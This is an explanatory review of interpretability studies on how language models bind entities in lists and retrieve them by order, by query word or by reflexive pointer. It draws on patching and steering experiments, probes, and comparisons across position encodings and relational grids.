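Nearly all the evidence for retrieval by order came from lists of at most seven groups, and in most of those lists order always predicted the pairing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups and designed texts in which looking up an item by order gives a different answer from looking it up by the words. Order controlled the answer near the start and end of a long list, but it was unreliable in the middle, where models depended more on two other mechanisms.

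### Three ways to find the answer

In these tasks, each clause of a text links a group of entities, and a question names part of one group and asks for another part. The entity named in the question is the query entity, and the answer is the target entity. For example, if the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", the question "What does Tim love?" has the query entity Tim and the target entity tea. For "Who loves tea?", the query entity is tea and the target entity is Tim.

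To answer, the model needs something in the vector at its last token that leads to the target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues define three possibilities, which for "What does Tim love?" work like this:

- The positional mechanism uses the order index of the group. The vector carries "fourth", and the model fetches the target from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism uses the query entity. The vector carries "Tim", and the model fetches the target from the group that contains Tim.
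- The reflexive mechanism uses the target entity. The vector carries a pointer to "tea", and the model fetches the token that matches the pointer.

All three are lookbacks, but their pointers carry different information.

The reflexive mechanism seems to require the model to have the answer before looking for it. It exists because information flows only from left to right. For "What does Tim love?", the lexical mechanism works because "tea" comes after "Tim", so the model can copy a code for Tim to the vector at "tea", where a later query for Tim will match it. For "Who loves tea?", a query for tea can't find the vector at "Tim", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and its vector can't contain anything about tea.

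Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model answers such questions by first copying a pointer from "Tim" forward to "tea" as it processes the passage. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model attends back to the "tea" in the passage and copies the pointer from there. It then copies the pointer to the last token, where attention uses it to find "Tim". The positional mechanism doesn't need these extra steps, because the vector at "Tim" can already record that three groups came before.

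They tested the route by blocking attention between tokens in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For questions whose target came first in its group, they blocked attention from the query entity in the question to the same word in the passage and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. For questions whose target came last, they blocked attention from the query entity to every entity in the passage, in all layers, and the model still got 90% right. So the model has to get the reflexive pointer from the passage, but it can build the lexical one from the question alone.

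### One patch, three predictions

In a normal run, the three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each original text with a second text that rearranges the same words:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
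| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They patched the vector at the last token from the second text into the original run, so the model had to use it to look something up in the original text. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

| What the model uses from the patched vector | Group it leads to in the original text | Answer |
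|---|---|---|
| The order index, "second" | Joe loves jam | jam |
| The query entity, "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| The pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing | Tim loves tea | tea |

The patch has to come after the last token has picked up the binding information but before it carries the answer. For each model, the researchers chose the last layer before retrieval starts. In Gemma-2-2B, the last token carries binding information in layers 16 to 18, so they patched layer 18.

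This test makes the signals conflict, which never happens in an ordinary run. The results show which signal controls the answer when they disagree, but not how much each contributes when they agree. In other cases, the positional signal pointed to the same group as the lexical or the reflexive one, and Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer they shared.

### Lists of 20 groups

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined Gemma-2-2B's answer almost by itself when the patched order index was at the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers.

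Many of the other answers in the middle matched none of the three predictions, but they clustered around the patched index and became rarer with distance from it. If the patch carried "tenth", for example, the model might answer with the item from the ninth or eleventh group. The 20% counts only exact hits, so it understates the influence of the order code. In the middle of a list, the code still indicates the approximate position, but not the exact group.

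This is likely because the order codes for the middle groups are hard to tell apart. Linear probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the model's activations, but the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups.

The mechanism that fills the gap depends on where the target stands in its group. Nine of the ten tasks have three entities per group, such as "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question names two of them:

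| Target | Question | Main mechanism in the middle of the list |
|---|---|---|
| First entity | Who played rock music on the piano? | Reflexive |
| Second entity | What music did John play on the piano? | Lexical and reflexive |
| Third entity | On what did John play rock music? | Lexical |

This fits the argument about left-to-right attention. When the target comes first, both query entities come after it, so the lexical mechanism can't work. When the target comes second, one query entity comes before it and one after, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can both work.

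Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the patching on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. All nine did two tasks, about objects in boxes and about musicians. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten tasks, which also cover laboratory experiments, sports and Python dictionaries. The same pattern appeared in every model and task. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models. The pattern also held when the researchers worded each group in one of 12 ways chosen at random, such as "was left in box" or "ended up in box".

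They also varied the list from 3 to 20 groups. The positional mechanism was weaker in the middle of the list than at the ends, and it weakened further as they added groups. Longer lists also have more tokens, so they padded the shorter ones with filler until every text was as long as the one with 20 groups. The results changed little, which suggests that at this scale the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

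The models can still answer correctly about groups in the middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in their conference slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, that accuracy stayed above 98% as the number of groups grew. The other two mechanisms evidently make up for the weak order code, at least with 20 groups.

A later test of the same small Gemma model points to the same conclusion. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that tests a hypothesis on many pairs of inputs and links the inputs whose activations are interchangeable under it. Only 24% of the possible links existed for the hypothesis that the model retrieves entities by group position alone. The method found, without inspecting individual list positions, that this hypothesis holds for some inputs and fails for many others.

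### Separating the pointer from the answer

The patching design can't distinguish a reflexive pointer from a finished answer stored in the patched vector. The reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", but "pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the model would output "pie" in either case.

To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer appears nowhere in the original. In their example, the original text is the same as before, but the question is "What does Ann love?", and the answer is "ale". The second text reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves cod, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the same question, so its answer is "cod". After the patch there are two possibilities:

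- If the vector contains the answer, the model should say "cod", because it can output a word whether or not the word is in the text.
- If the vector contains a pointer to "cod", the pointer has nothing to match in the original text, and the model shouldn't say "cod".

The experiment used Gemma-2-2B with targets in first place, where the reflexive mechanism is strongest. When the usual layer was patched, the model did not give the absent word. It did give the absent word when the patch was made one layer later, after retrieval, so the first result cannot be explained by the model simply avoiding answers that are missing from the text. The vector therefore changes from a pointer to an answer between these two layers.

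Another experiment supports this. The researchers used the ordinary paired texts, in which the target does appear in the original, and blocked attention from the last token to that target. The model could then no longer answer with the target when they patched the usual layer, but it could when they patched the next one.

They also made the lexical pointer useless by replacing Ann in the second text with a new name, Max. Both here and when the target was absent, the model relied on order instead, with the same spread of near misses around the patched index.

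### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in one formula. For a list of n groups, let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of the candidate answer in group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref(i_R) · 1{i = i_R}

N is the Gaussian bell curve, with its centre at i_P and a width of σ. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. These are one-hot terms. The positional term raises the scores of a whole neighbourhood. Its width depends on the place in the list:

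σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The weight w_pos is the same for every place in the list, but w_lex and w_ref each have a separate value for each place. With 20 groups, there are 44 numbers to learn from data.

The patched example with jam, ale and pie shows how the terms combine. There i_P = 2, i_L = 1 and i_R = 3. Take the made-up weights w_pos = 10, w_lex = 2 and w_ref = 1, and let σ be 1. The bell curve is 0.40 at its centre, 0.24 one step away and 0.05 two steps away. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

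| Answer | Positional term | Lexical term | Reflexive term | Score | Probability (σ = 1) | Probability (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 2.42 | 2 | 0 | 4.42 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| jam | 3.99 | 0 | 0 | 3.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| pie | 2.42 | 0 | 1 | 3.42 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| tea | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With the wide curve, the lexical term is enough to make "ale" the most likely answer. In the last column the weights are the same but σ is 0.5, so the curve is taller and narrower, and "jam" gets nearly all the probability. A change in the sharpness of the order code can therefore switch which mechanism determines the answer, even if the lexical and reflexive signals keep the same strength.

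To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for each combination of the three indices on the musicians task with Gemma-2-2B. Averaging the probabilities for each combination gave 8,000 distributions. They learned the weights from 70% of these and split the rest between validation and testing. They scored the fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

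| Version of the formula | Target first | Target second | Target third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Sharp positional term (one-hot) with the other two | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian positional term alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
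| Sharp positional term alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. The older account, in which the model selects exactly one group by its order, averages 0.44, below the 0.50 of a uniform guess. Dropping the lexical term has little effect when the target comes first, and dropping the reflexive term has little effect when the target comes third, as expected from the patching results.

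However, the lexical and reflexive terms account for less than half of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95. The sharp positional term gives no probability to neighbouring groups, so it does badly on near misses. A Gaussian positional term, which lets the order code be fuzzy, averages 0.76 on its own. The pattern is the same for Qwen2.5-7B on this task, where the averages are 0.55 for the sharp term, 0.83 for the Gaussian term and 0.93 for the full formula.

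The formula also describes averages over many patched runs, so a similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean it predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula adds the three terms, although the researchers saw the signals interact. When the lexical index was close to the positional one, the lexical signal grew stronger and the positional signal weaker. When the lexical index was close to the reflexive one, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical signal. The good fit suggests that these interactions are small on average.

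### Filler text and facts lost in the middle

Language models often use information in the middle of a long text less well than information near the beginning or end, an effect called "lost in the middle". To test whether binding could help explain it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 500 tokens of filler after each group, for a total of about 10,000. The filler was made of phrases like "this is a known fact", which contain nothing to bind.

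On the boxes task, Gemma-2-2B used much the same mixture of mechanisms after a tenfold increase in length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism declined, and the positional mechanism and the near misses increased slightly. At 10,000 tokens, the order code had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. The researchers suggest that a weakening lexical mechanism and an increasingly noisy positional one might together cause the lost-in-the-middle effect.

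This link is plausible but not demonstrated. The experiment measures how a patch redirects answers, not where the model makes mistakes on its own. The damage to the order code also covers most of the first half of the list, not only its middle.

Two other explanations from 2026 don't involve binding:

- *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the effect follows from the structure of deep transformers that read from left to right. In this model the weakness is present before training, and changes to the position encoding treat only a symptom.
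- Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, attribute part of the effect to the weaker signal that RoPE gives between distant tokens. They improved scores on two long-context tests, without further training, by reassigning token positions according to their relevance to the question.

Both causes could operate alongside noisy order codes. The padded lists suggest crowding matters in short texts, and the filler test suggests distance matters in long ones.

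The size of the effect also varies widely between models. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a text made of other problems with their solutions. At 64,000 tokens, moving the problem to the middle cut MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy from 96% to 8% but did not lower DeepSeek-V3.2's. When the filler problems came without solutions, the four newest models in the study also scored 16 to 56 percentage points lower with the problem in the middle.

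Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. These errors look like retrieval from the wrong group, but the study measured only answers, so the models may have misread which problem the question referred to rather than failed to bind a known query to its target.

### Crowded order codes

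The reason order codes are sharp at the start of a list and blurred later is partly geometric. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) recorded how the vector at the last token changes when a question about a list switches from one person to another, such as from what Alice eats to what Bob eats. The change was nearly the same whatever the names were, and it reversed when the two facts swapped positions. Averaging the change over many lists gives a steering vector that moves the lookup from one position to another.

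Zhou added such vectors to questions about new lists of four facts. The answer switched to the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. The vectors encode a fact's position in the list, not a name's. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact, and in at least 96% of such cases the vector at the last token was closer to the code for the second fact.

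In lists of up to eight facts, the codes form a chain whose later links get shorter. Shorter links make neighbouring codes easier to confuse, because noise can push a vector from one towards the other. If two codes are a distance d apart and the noise has a standard deviation of s in every direction, the model will confuse them when the noise towards the other code exceeds d/2. The chance of this is about 2% when d = 4s and about 31% when d = s. In Zhou's tests, the distance from a code to its nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the variation in how often a steering vector reached it, after allowing for differences between models. Steering worked best towards the first fact, worse towards the middle ones, and in most lists slightly better again towards the last.

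Zhou's results establish that order of mention is often enough to redirect retrieval in short lists. Zhou also concludes that models find a stated fact by this order and not by the name in the question, which seems to leave no role for the lexical mechanism. There is some direct support for this conclusion, since in the layers where steering worked best, knowing which person the question named explained at most a further 10% of the variation in the last token's vector. But the steering vectors come from lists with other names, so they can carry only order, and the model tested by Gur-Arieh and colleagues also fell back on order when given a name that the original text didn't contain. Zhou accepts that long lists also draw on lexical and reflexive retrieval.

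Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found both kinds of signal inside single attention heads. They used lists that put nine objects in nine boxes and selected the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. To isolate the order signal, they did the following:

1. Take the query at the last token and the key at the box with the same order index. Multiply them into a grid, as in Smolensky's tensor product, and average the grids over many lists.
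2. Do the same with keys from boxes that have a different order index.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. Whatever doesn't depend on matching order cancels out.
4. Find the few directions that account for nearly all of the remaining grid.

For the lexical signal, they compared the queried object's box with the same box in a copy of the text that asks about a different object.

The order signal took up two or three directions and the lexical signal nine or ten, and neither number seemed to depend on the length of the list. With so few directions for order, it makes sense that codes crowd together as a list grows. Swapping either the order part or the lexical part of two boxes' keys moved some of the head's attention from one box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect.

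This is good evidence that the two mechanisms work side by side rather than in separate parts of the network. It doesn't cover the reflexive mechanism, which the researchers did not look for. The two signals together also did not fully explain the heads' attention scores.

### Models with other position encodings

All nine models in the 2025 study use RoPE in every layer. Many newer models encode position differently across layers, and *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) tested whether this changes how they retrieve. It applied the same paired texts and all ten tasks to 22 models. Thirteen, including the original nine, use RoPE uniformly. The other nine are hybrids, which use different settings in different layers or omit the position encoding in some.

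For each model, they counted the answers that followed each mechanism and divided the positional count by the sum of the lexical and reflexive counts. A few of the models show the range:

| Model | Type | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answers | No change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | RoPE | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 1.85 |
| Gemma-2 27B | RoPE | 33.0% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 25.1% | 8.2% | 0.98 |
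| Llama-3.1 8B | RoPE | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% | 27.4% | 8.0% | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% | 30.8% | 6.1% | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Hybrid | 20.9% | 19.7% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 2.4% | 0.34 |
| Gemma-4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 0.28 |

The positional mechanism had the largest share in every RoPE model, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in every hybrid. This confirms that all three mechanisms exist in a wider set of models, but their mixture varies. The scores of the two types don't overlap, but the gap between the lowest RoPE model (0.59) and the highest hybrid (0.53) is small, and the ordering doesn't hold for every task.

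Counting only exact hits probably understates the role of order, especially in models with many "other answers", because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these were mostly near misses around the positional index. In Gemma-4 12B, the patch left the answer unchanged 40% of the time, so the ratio for that model is based on about half of the samples.

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides position encoding. For a cleaner comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used three 665-million-parameter models that other researchers had trained in the same way. The first uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second also uses RoPE in every layer, but half its layers attend only to a window of the 128 nearest tokens. The third has the same windows but no position encoding in the layers with full attention.

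On the boxes task, the positional share was 17.6% in the plain model, 19.4% in the model with windows and 10.0% in the model without full-range position encoding. Linear probes on the answer tokens read the order index with 94.8%, 91.6% and 82.7% accuracy respectively, but identified the object in the box about 99% of the time in all three. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a layer that sees the whole text without position information has trouble producing a consistent order code, so the model learns to rely on the words. Even the plain model relied mostly on lexical retrieval (56.6%), which they attribute to a strong lexical bias in the task.

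The difference may matter for performance. The model without full-range position encoding did much better when it had to return several values from a long text, scoring 80.8% on one such test against 35.0% for the plain model. It did worse, though, when it had to pick one of four keys, each made of four words. It scored 88.2% against the plain model's 97.0% when the keys had no words in common, and 57.4% against 84.6% when they had two. A model that looks things up by content can be expected to confuse items with similar content. But the model with windows and RoPE also did worse than the plain model on this task, without any shift away from the positional mechanism, so the mixture of mechanisms can't be the whole explanation.

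Enouen and Galhotra also briefly examined three models that replace most of their attention layers with other ways of passing information along the text. In two of them, RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B, nearly half of the answers fit none of the three mechanisms. It is not clear whether these models retrieve in some other way or are just too small to do the tasks well.

### What the templates leave out

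The texts in the 2025 study are lists in which every entity is different, so no person appears in two groups and no two people love the same thing. The question always repeats a word from the text exactly, so the lexical mechanism never has to match "the drink" with "ale" or "her brother" with "Joe". The filler contains no other people or objects that might compete with those in the groups.

The pairs also never change within a text, so the tests would not detect the redirected lookup that Oh and Demberg found when two boxes swap contents.

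Repeated entities are a more basic problem, because each mechanism relies on its pointer leading to one place. If Ann and Joe both love ale, the word "ale" doesn't identify a single group. If Ann appears in two clauses, one saying what she loves and the other what she hates, "Ann" matches both, and the model also needs to know which relation the question is about.

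## 2026: grids of entities and relations, and two entities on one token

Two studies from April 2026 used more crowded texts than the usual lists of entity-attribute pairs. One gave each entity several attributes, so a question had to specify both an entity and a relation. It found a grid of codes, with a place for each combination of entity and relation. The other examined what happens when one token carries facts about two entities.

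### An index for the entity and an index for the relation

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, tested whether a model marks each attribute with two indices, one for its entity and one for its relation. Both indices follow the order of introduction, so the first entity and the first relation each have index 1. The same researchers had found a single direction that encodes order in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*.

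Each text has three entities, four relations and twelve attributes. One begins "The boot is manufactured in Mexico and designed in Jordan" and goes on to describe a radio and a chair:

| | 1: manufactured in | 2: designed in | 3: exported to | 4: banned in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: boot** | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
| **2: radio** | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
| **3: chair** | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

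The researchers call each place in this table a cell, and France is in cell [2, 3]. If the text gave the radio's export market before its manufacturer, France would still be in [2, 3], because the boot's sentence had already set the order of the relations.

The dataset has 1,000 texts for each of five domains, which cover countries, cities, jobs, objects, and people's families and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the formulaic sentences as short stories. The experiments used Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

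### Finding the grid

To look for the two indices in the activations, Dai and colleagues used Partial Least Squares (PLS) regression. Unlike PCA, which receives no labels, PLS finds directions along which the activations vary together with a set of labels. If the vectors varied a lot with a country's continent and only a little with the entity index, PCA would pick out the continent and PLS the entity index. PLS works like this:

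1. Save the vector at every attribute token in layer 15 of 32, and label it with the attribute's two indices. The vector at "France" gets the label [2, 3].
2. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix *H* and the labels as the rows of a matrix *Y*. Find the direction *w* in activation space, and the weighting *c* of the two indices, that make the covariance between *Hw* and *Yc* as large as possible. This *w* is the first component.
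3. Remove from *H* whatever the first component accounts for, and look for the next component in what remains.
4. Predict the two indices from a vector's coordinates along the components.

The measure of success is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The fit was nearly perfect with two to five components, and more components added little. The signal was strongest in layers 10 to 20 and peaked at about layer 15.

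The attribute vectors formed a rough grid when plotted along the first two components. One direction separated the three entities and another the four relations. Qwen3-8B had a similar grid.

### One region for each cell

Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses the grid by asking questions that don't name the relation, such as "given like boot to Mexico, radio to". The model has to infer from the example that the question is about the country of manufacture, and answer "Japan". With a direct question like "The radio is manufactured in", it could find the same phrase in the text and copy the next word.

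They then swept attributes across the grid. They picked 10,000 points in the plane of the first two components and moved an attribute's vector towards each point in turn:

h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh)

Here h is the vector at the attribute token, W gives its coordinates in the plane, p is the chosen point and α sets the strength of the edit. After each edit, they asked the question that the attribute answered and recorded the attribute's score. They did this for the attributes in 50 texts and marked which cell's attribute scored highest at each point.

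The resulting map has one region for each combination of entity and relation. An attribute's score is highest near the centre of its region and falls smoothly towards the edges. In some domains a region is missing, which the researchers traced to overlap between neighbouring cells that two dimensions can't always separate.

The map is weaker evidence than it looks because part of the pattern follows from the design. Moving "Japan" towards the centre of its own cell hardly changes its vector, so its score should be highest there if the model is at all sensitive to this plane. The sweep shows that the model relies on an attribute being in the right place, but not that it would answer "Japan" for another cell if "Japan" were moved there.

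The control experiment compares two ways of disturbing an attribute's vector:

h* = h + αWᵀ(Wh)

h* = h + αRᵀ(Wh)

The first pushes the vector along the grid's own directions, and the second uses the same coordinates but pushes along random directions R. As α increased, accuracy fell sharply with the first but hardly changed with the second. This supports the claim that the model uses the grid, although random directions are again a fairly weak control.

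### Looking up a cell

Dai and colleagues propose that the model answers "given like boot to Mexico, radio to" in four steps:

1. The vector at "Mexico" in the question supplies the relation index, 1.
2. The vector at "radio" supplies the entity index, 2.
3. The last token collects both, which together give the cell [2, 1].
4. The model finds the attribute in the text with the same indices, "Japan", and outputs it.

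This is a lookback with a two-part pointer. In the stories about Bob and Carla, the parts were the character and the object.

To test the steps, the researchers changed one index at a time. They took the average difference in grid coordinates between tokens with one index and tokens with the next, and added it to the vector in layers 10 to 20. In the product example, the account predicts these answers:

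| Edit | Cell | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | [2, 1] | Japan |
| Raise the relation index at "Mexico" | [2, 2] | Brazil |
| Raise the entity index at "radio" | [3, 1] | Sweden |

They also made both kinds of edit directly at the last token. In all five domains and both models, the edits lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the expected one. This is better evidence for the account than the sweep, because the answer moves towards a particular neighbouring cell. However, they reported changes in scores rather than how often the answer switched, and they searched for the edit strength that worked best.

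They also patched attention heads one at a time at the last token, using a second text in which the same question leads to a different cell. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had large effects. Replacing their outputs with averages cut accuracy far more than doing the same to random heads.

### Order or meaning

The entity index probably encodes order. The researchers drew the entities at random, so the second entity could be a radio in one text and a ring in another. The relation index is harder to interpret because the relations always appear in the same order in the sample texts for each domain. The country texts introduce "manufactured in" first and "designed in" second, so a code for the meaning of "designed in" would look the same as a code for "second relation".

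Dai and colleagues ran several tests that bear on this:

- **Shuffled sentences.** They left the first entity's sentence alone and changed the order of the attributes for the other two. Components fitted to the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, and the reverse also held. The relation index is therefore not simply the place of an attribute within its own sentence. Order of introduction and meaning both fit this result.
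- **Similar relations.** They wrote texts in which some relations are close in meaning. In one, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In the grid's coordinates, "coach" was close to "editor", and "guard" was close to "student". When they made the last three relations similar instead of the last two, the last three attributes clustered. Pure order would give the same spacing whatever the relations meant.
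- **Other numbers.** They replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 1, 5, 30, 100. PLS predicted these almost as well, and the researchers concluded that the model encodes the order of the cells and not particular numbers. But they tried only sequences that increase. With enough components, a linear method can often fit any numbers to well-separated groups, so a scrambled sequence like 1, 3, 2, 4 would have been a useful comparison.
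- **Other domains.** Components fitted to one domain predicted the indices in another only moderately well. In Dai and colleagues' shorter version of the work, from March 2026, R² was typically between 0.45 and 0.8. "Manufactured in" and "was born in" have the same index but different meanings, so some transfer suggests a code for order. However, the entity index alone could produce part of it.

The relation code therefore seems to mix order with meaning. The two would be easier to separate if half of the texts introduced "designed in" first.

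Because transfer between domains was imperfect, the researchers also asked whether all domains share one grid. They concluded that each domain has its own grid, and that these grids are shifted copies of each other. Adding the average difference between two domains to the vectors improved transfer. But they calculated this shift separately for each cell, so the shift could reveal which cell an attribute belongs to. Predicting the indices from the shift alone did worse than using the unshifted vectors for some pairs of domains and better for others, so at least part of the improvement may come from the shift revealing the cell.

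### Less regular texts

Every entity in the main texts has all four relations, so the underlying table has no gaps. Dai and colleagues therefore also tested 13 patterns with some relations missing. In one, the first person has a birthplace and a current home, the second has a city they love and one they dislike, and the third has a birthplace and a city they dislike. The fit stayed at about 0.95 in every pattern. It also stayed high when the text introduced all the entities before returning to each one, which put an entity's attributes further apart.

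They also compared their method with the binding subspace that Feng and colleagues derived from second derivatives in 2024. The test texts state where a nurse and a CEO live, then give the sex of the person living in each country. Tulu-2-13b has to link the CEO to "female" through the country. The scores show how often each method made the right link when it matched a gender stereotype and when it contradicted one:

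| Method | Matches the stereotype | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Binding subspace from 2024 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Entity index from the grid | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The 0.94 score is well above that of the model's own answers, so the vectors contain the right link even when the model's answer follows the stereotype. The comparison with the 2024 method is less fair because Dai and colleagues fitted their components to labelled texts made from the same templates, while the older subspace came from 20 passages about people and countries. They also had to estimate the 2024 method's scores from a bar chart.

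Real documents are much less tidy than synthetic texts. On Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with labelled relations, the indices were easier to predict in documents that resembled the training documents. The researchers list their reliance on synthetic texts as a limitation. They also leave open how the model decides which entities get an index, and what happens when something changes role, for example when the radio's designer becomes the subject of the next paragraph.

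### Facts about two entities on one token

Each attribute token in the grid belongs to one entity, but a token's vector can also carry information about an entity described earlier in the text. In April 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested how much of this information the vector carries and whether the model uses it.

The researchers gave Qwen3-32B texts that describe eight people in turn, each with one of 15 traits shown through behaviour, such as waking at dawn without an alarm. They saved the vector at each of the four full stops in every description and trained probes to identify the trait of every person mentioned so far.

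An ordinary linear probe isn't enough for this, because it gives one answer per vector. At the end of Bob's description the right answer is one trait if the question is about Bob and another if it is about Alice. The multi-slot probe has several sets of weights, called slots, and learns which slot to use for which person. In outline, its prediction for person *e* at token *t* is

prediction(t, e) = Σₖ πₖ(t, e) · pₖ(hₜ)

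Here hₜ is the vector at the token, and pₖ(hₜ) is slot k's prediction from it. The routing weight πₖ(t, e) sets how much slot k counts for that token and person, and the weights for all slots add up to 1. All tokens share the same slots, so each slot is trained on many people. If the model kept all the traits in one format, extra slots wouldn't help.

A toy example shows why separate slots are useful. Suppose the first two numbers of a vector hold the current person's trait and the last two hold the previous person's, with (1, 0) for tall and (0, 1) for cool. After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the vector is (0, 1, 1, 0). If Alice were cool and Bob tall, it would be (1, 0, 0, 1). If both traits were added into the same two numbers, the vector would be (1, 1) in both cases and would not show who was tall.

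The accuracy of the probe depended on the number of slots:

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

These figures look low because they average over everyone mentioned so far. The eight descriptions give 36 combinations of a description and a person to identify, of which the current person accounts for 8 and the previous person for 7. A probe that always identified the current person's trait and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that always identified the previous person's trait as well would score about 46%. The results for one and two slots are close to these scores.

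The routing weights fit this reading. One slot is used for the current entity at every token, and another for the entity just before it. The third slot mostly adds information about distant entities, especially the first person in the text. The current-entity and prior-entity slots are nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.11, so knowing the direction that means "tall" for the current person is little help in finding the one that means "tall" for the previous person.

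To check that the slots weren't a product of the probe's design, the researchers also trained a separate ordinary probe for each combination of token and person. Accuracy followed the same pattern. It was high for the current person, moderate for the previous one and low for most others, though the first person remained readable throughout. Average accuracy was lower, at 50.3%, probably because each probe had less data.

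The two main slots also appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing people. The other slots varied between models and formats, and the neat structure broke down when one turn described several people.

### Where the model uses the previous entity

To find out whether the model uses the previous person's trait, the researchers tested four kinds of question with short lists, in which Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny and David is brave.

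**Who came after Alice?** In the first list, Bob follows Alice and David follows Carol, so the answer is Bob. The second list swaps Alice and Carol, so the answer is David. Bob's and David's sentences have the same words in both lists, but the person before each of them is different. When the researchers patched the tokens of these two sentences from the second list into the first, the tokens of David's sentence carried the information that Alice came before him, and the model's scores shifted from Bob to David. Patching only the keys had a larger effect than patching only the values. This suggests that attention finds the token marked "previous person: Alice" and reads the name there.

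**Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits?** Here patching would not have been a clean test, because it could carry over a conflict that the model had already detected. The researchers used steering instead. From 1,000 lists with random traits, they calculated the average vector at a trait word when the previous person had trait x, which they write as v_prior(x). To create a false conflict at "cool", they added

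0.1 × (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall))

This vector replaces "the previous person is tall" with "the previous person is uncool". Adding it to the input of the MLP layers made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. Adding it to the keys and values had no such effect. The MLP layers process each token separately, so they can only compare two people if facts about both are on the same token.

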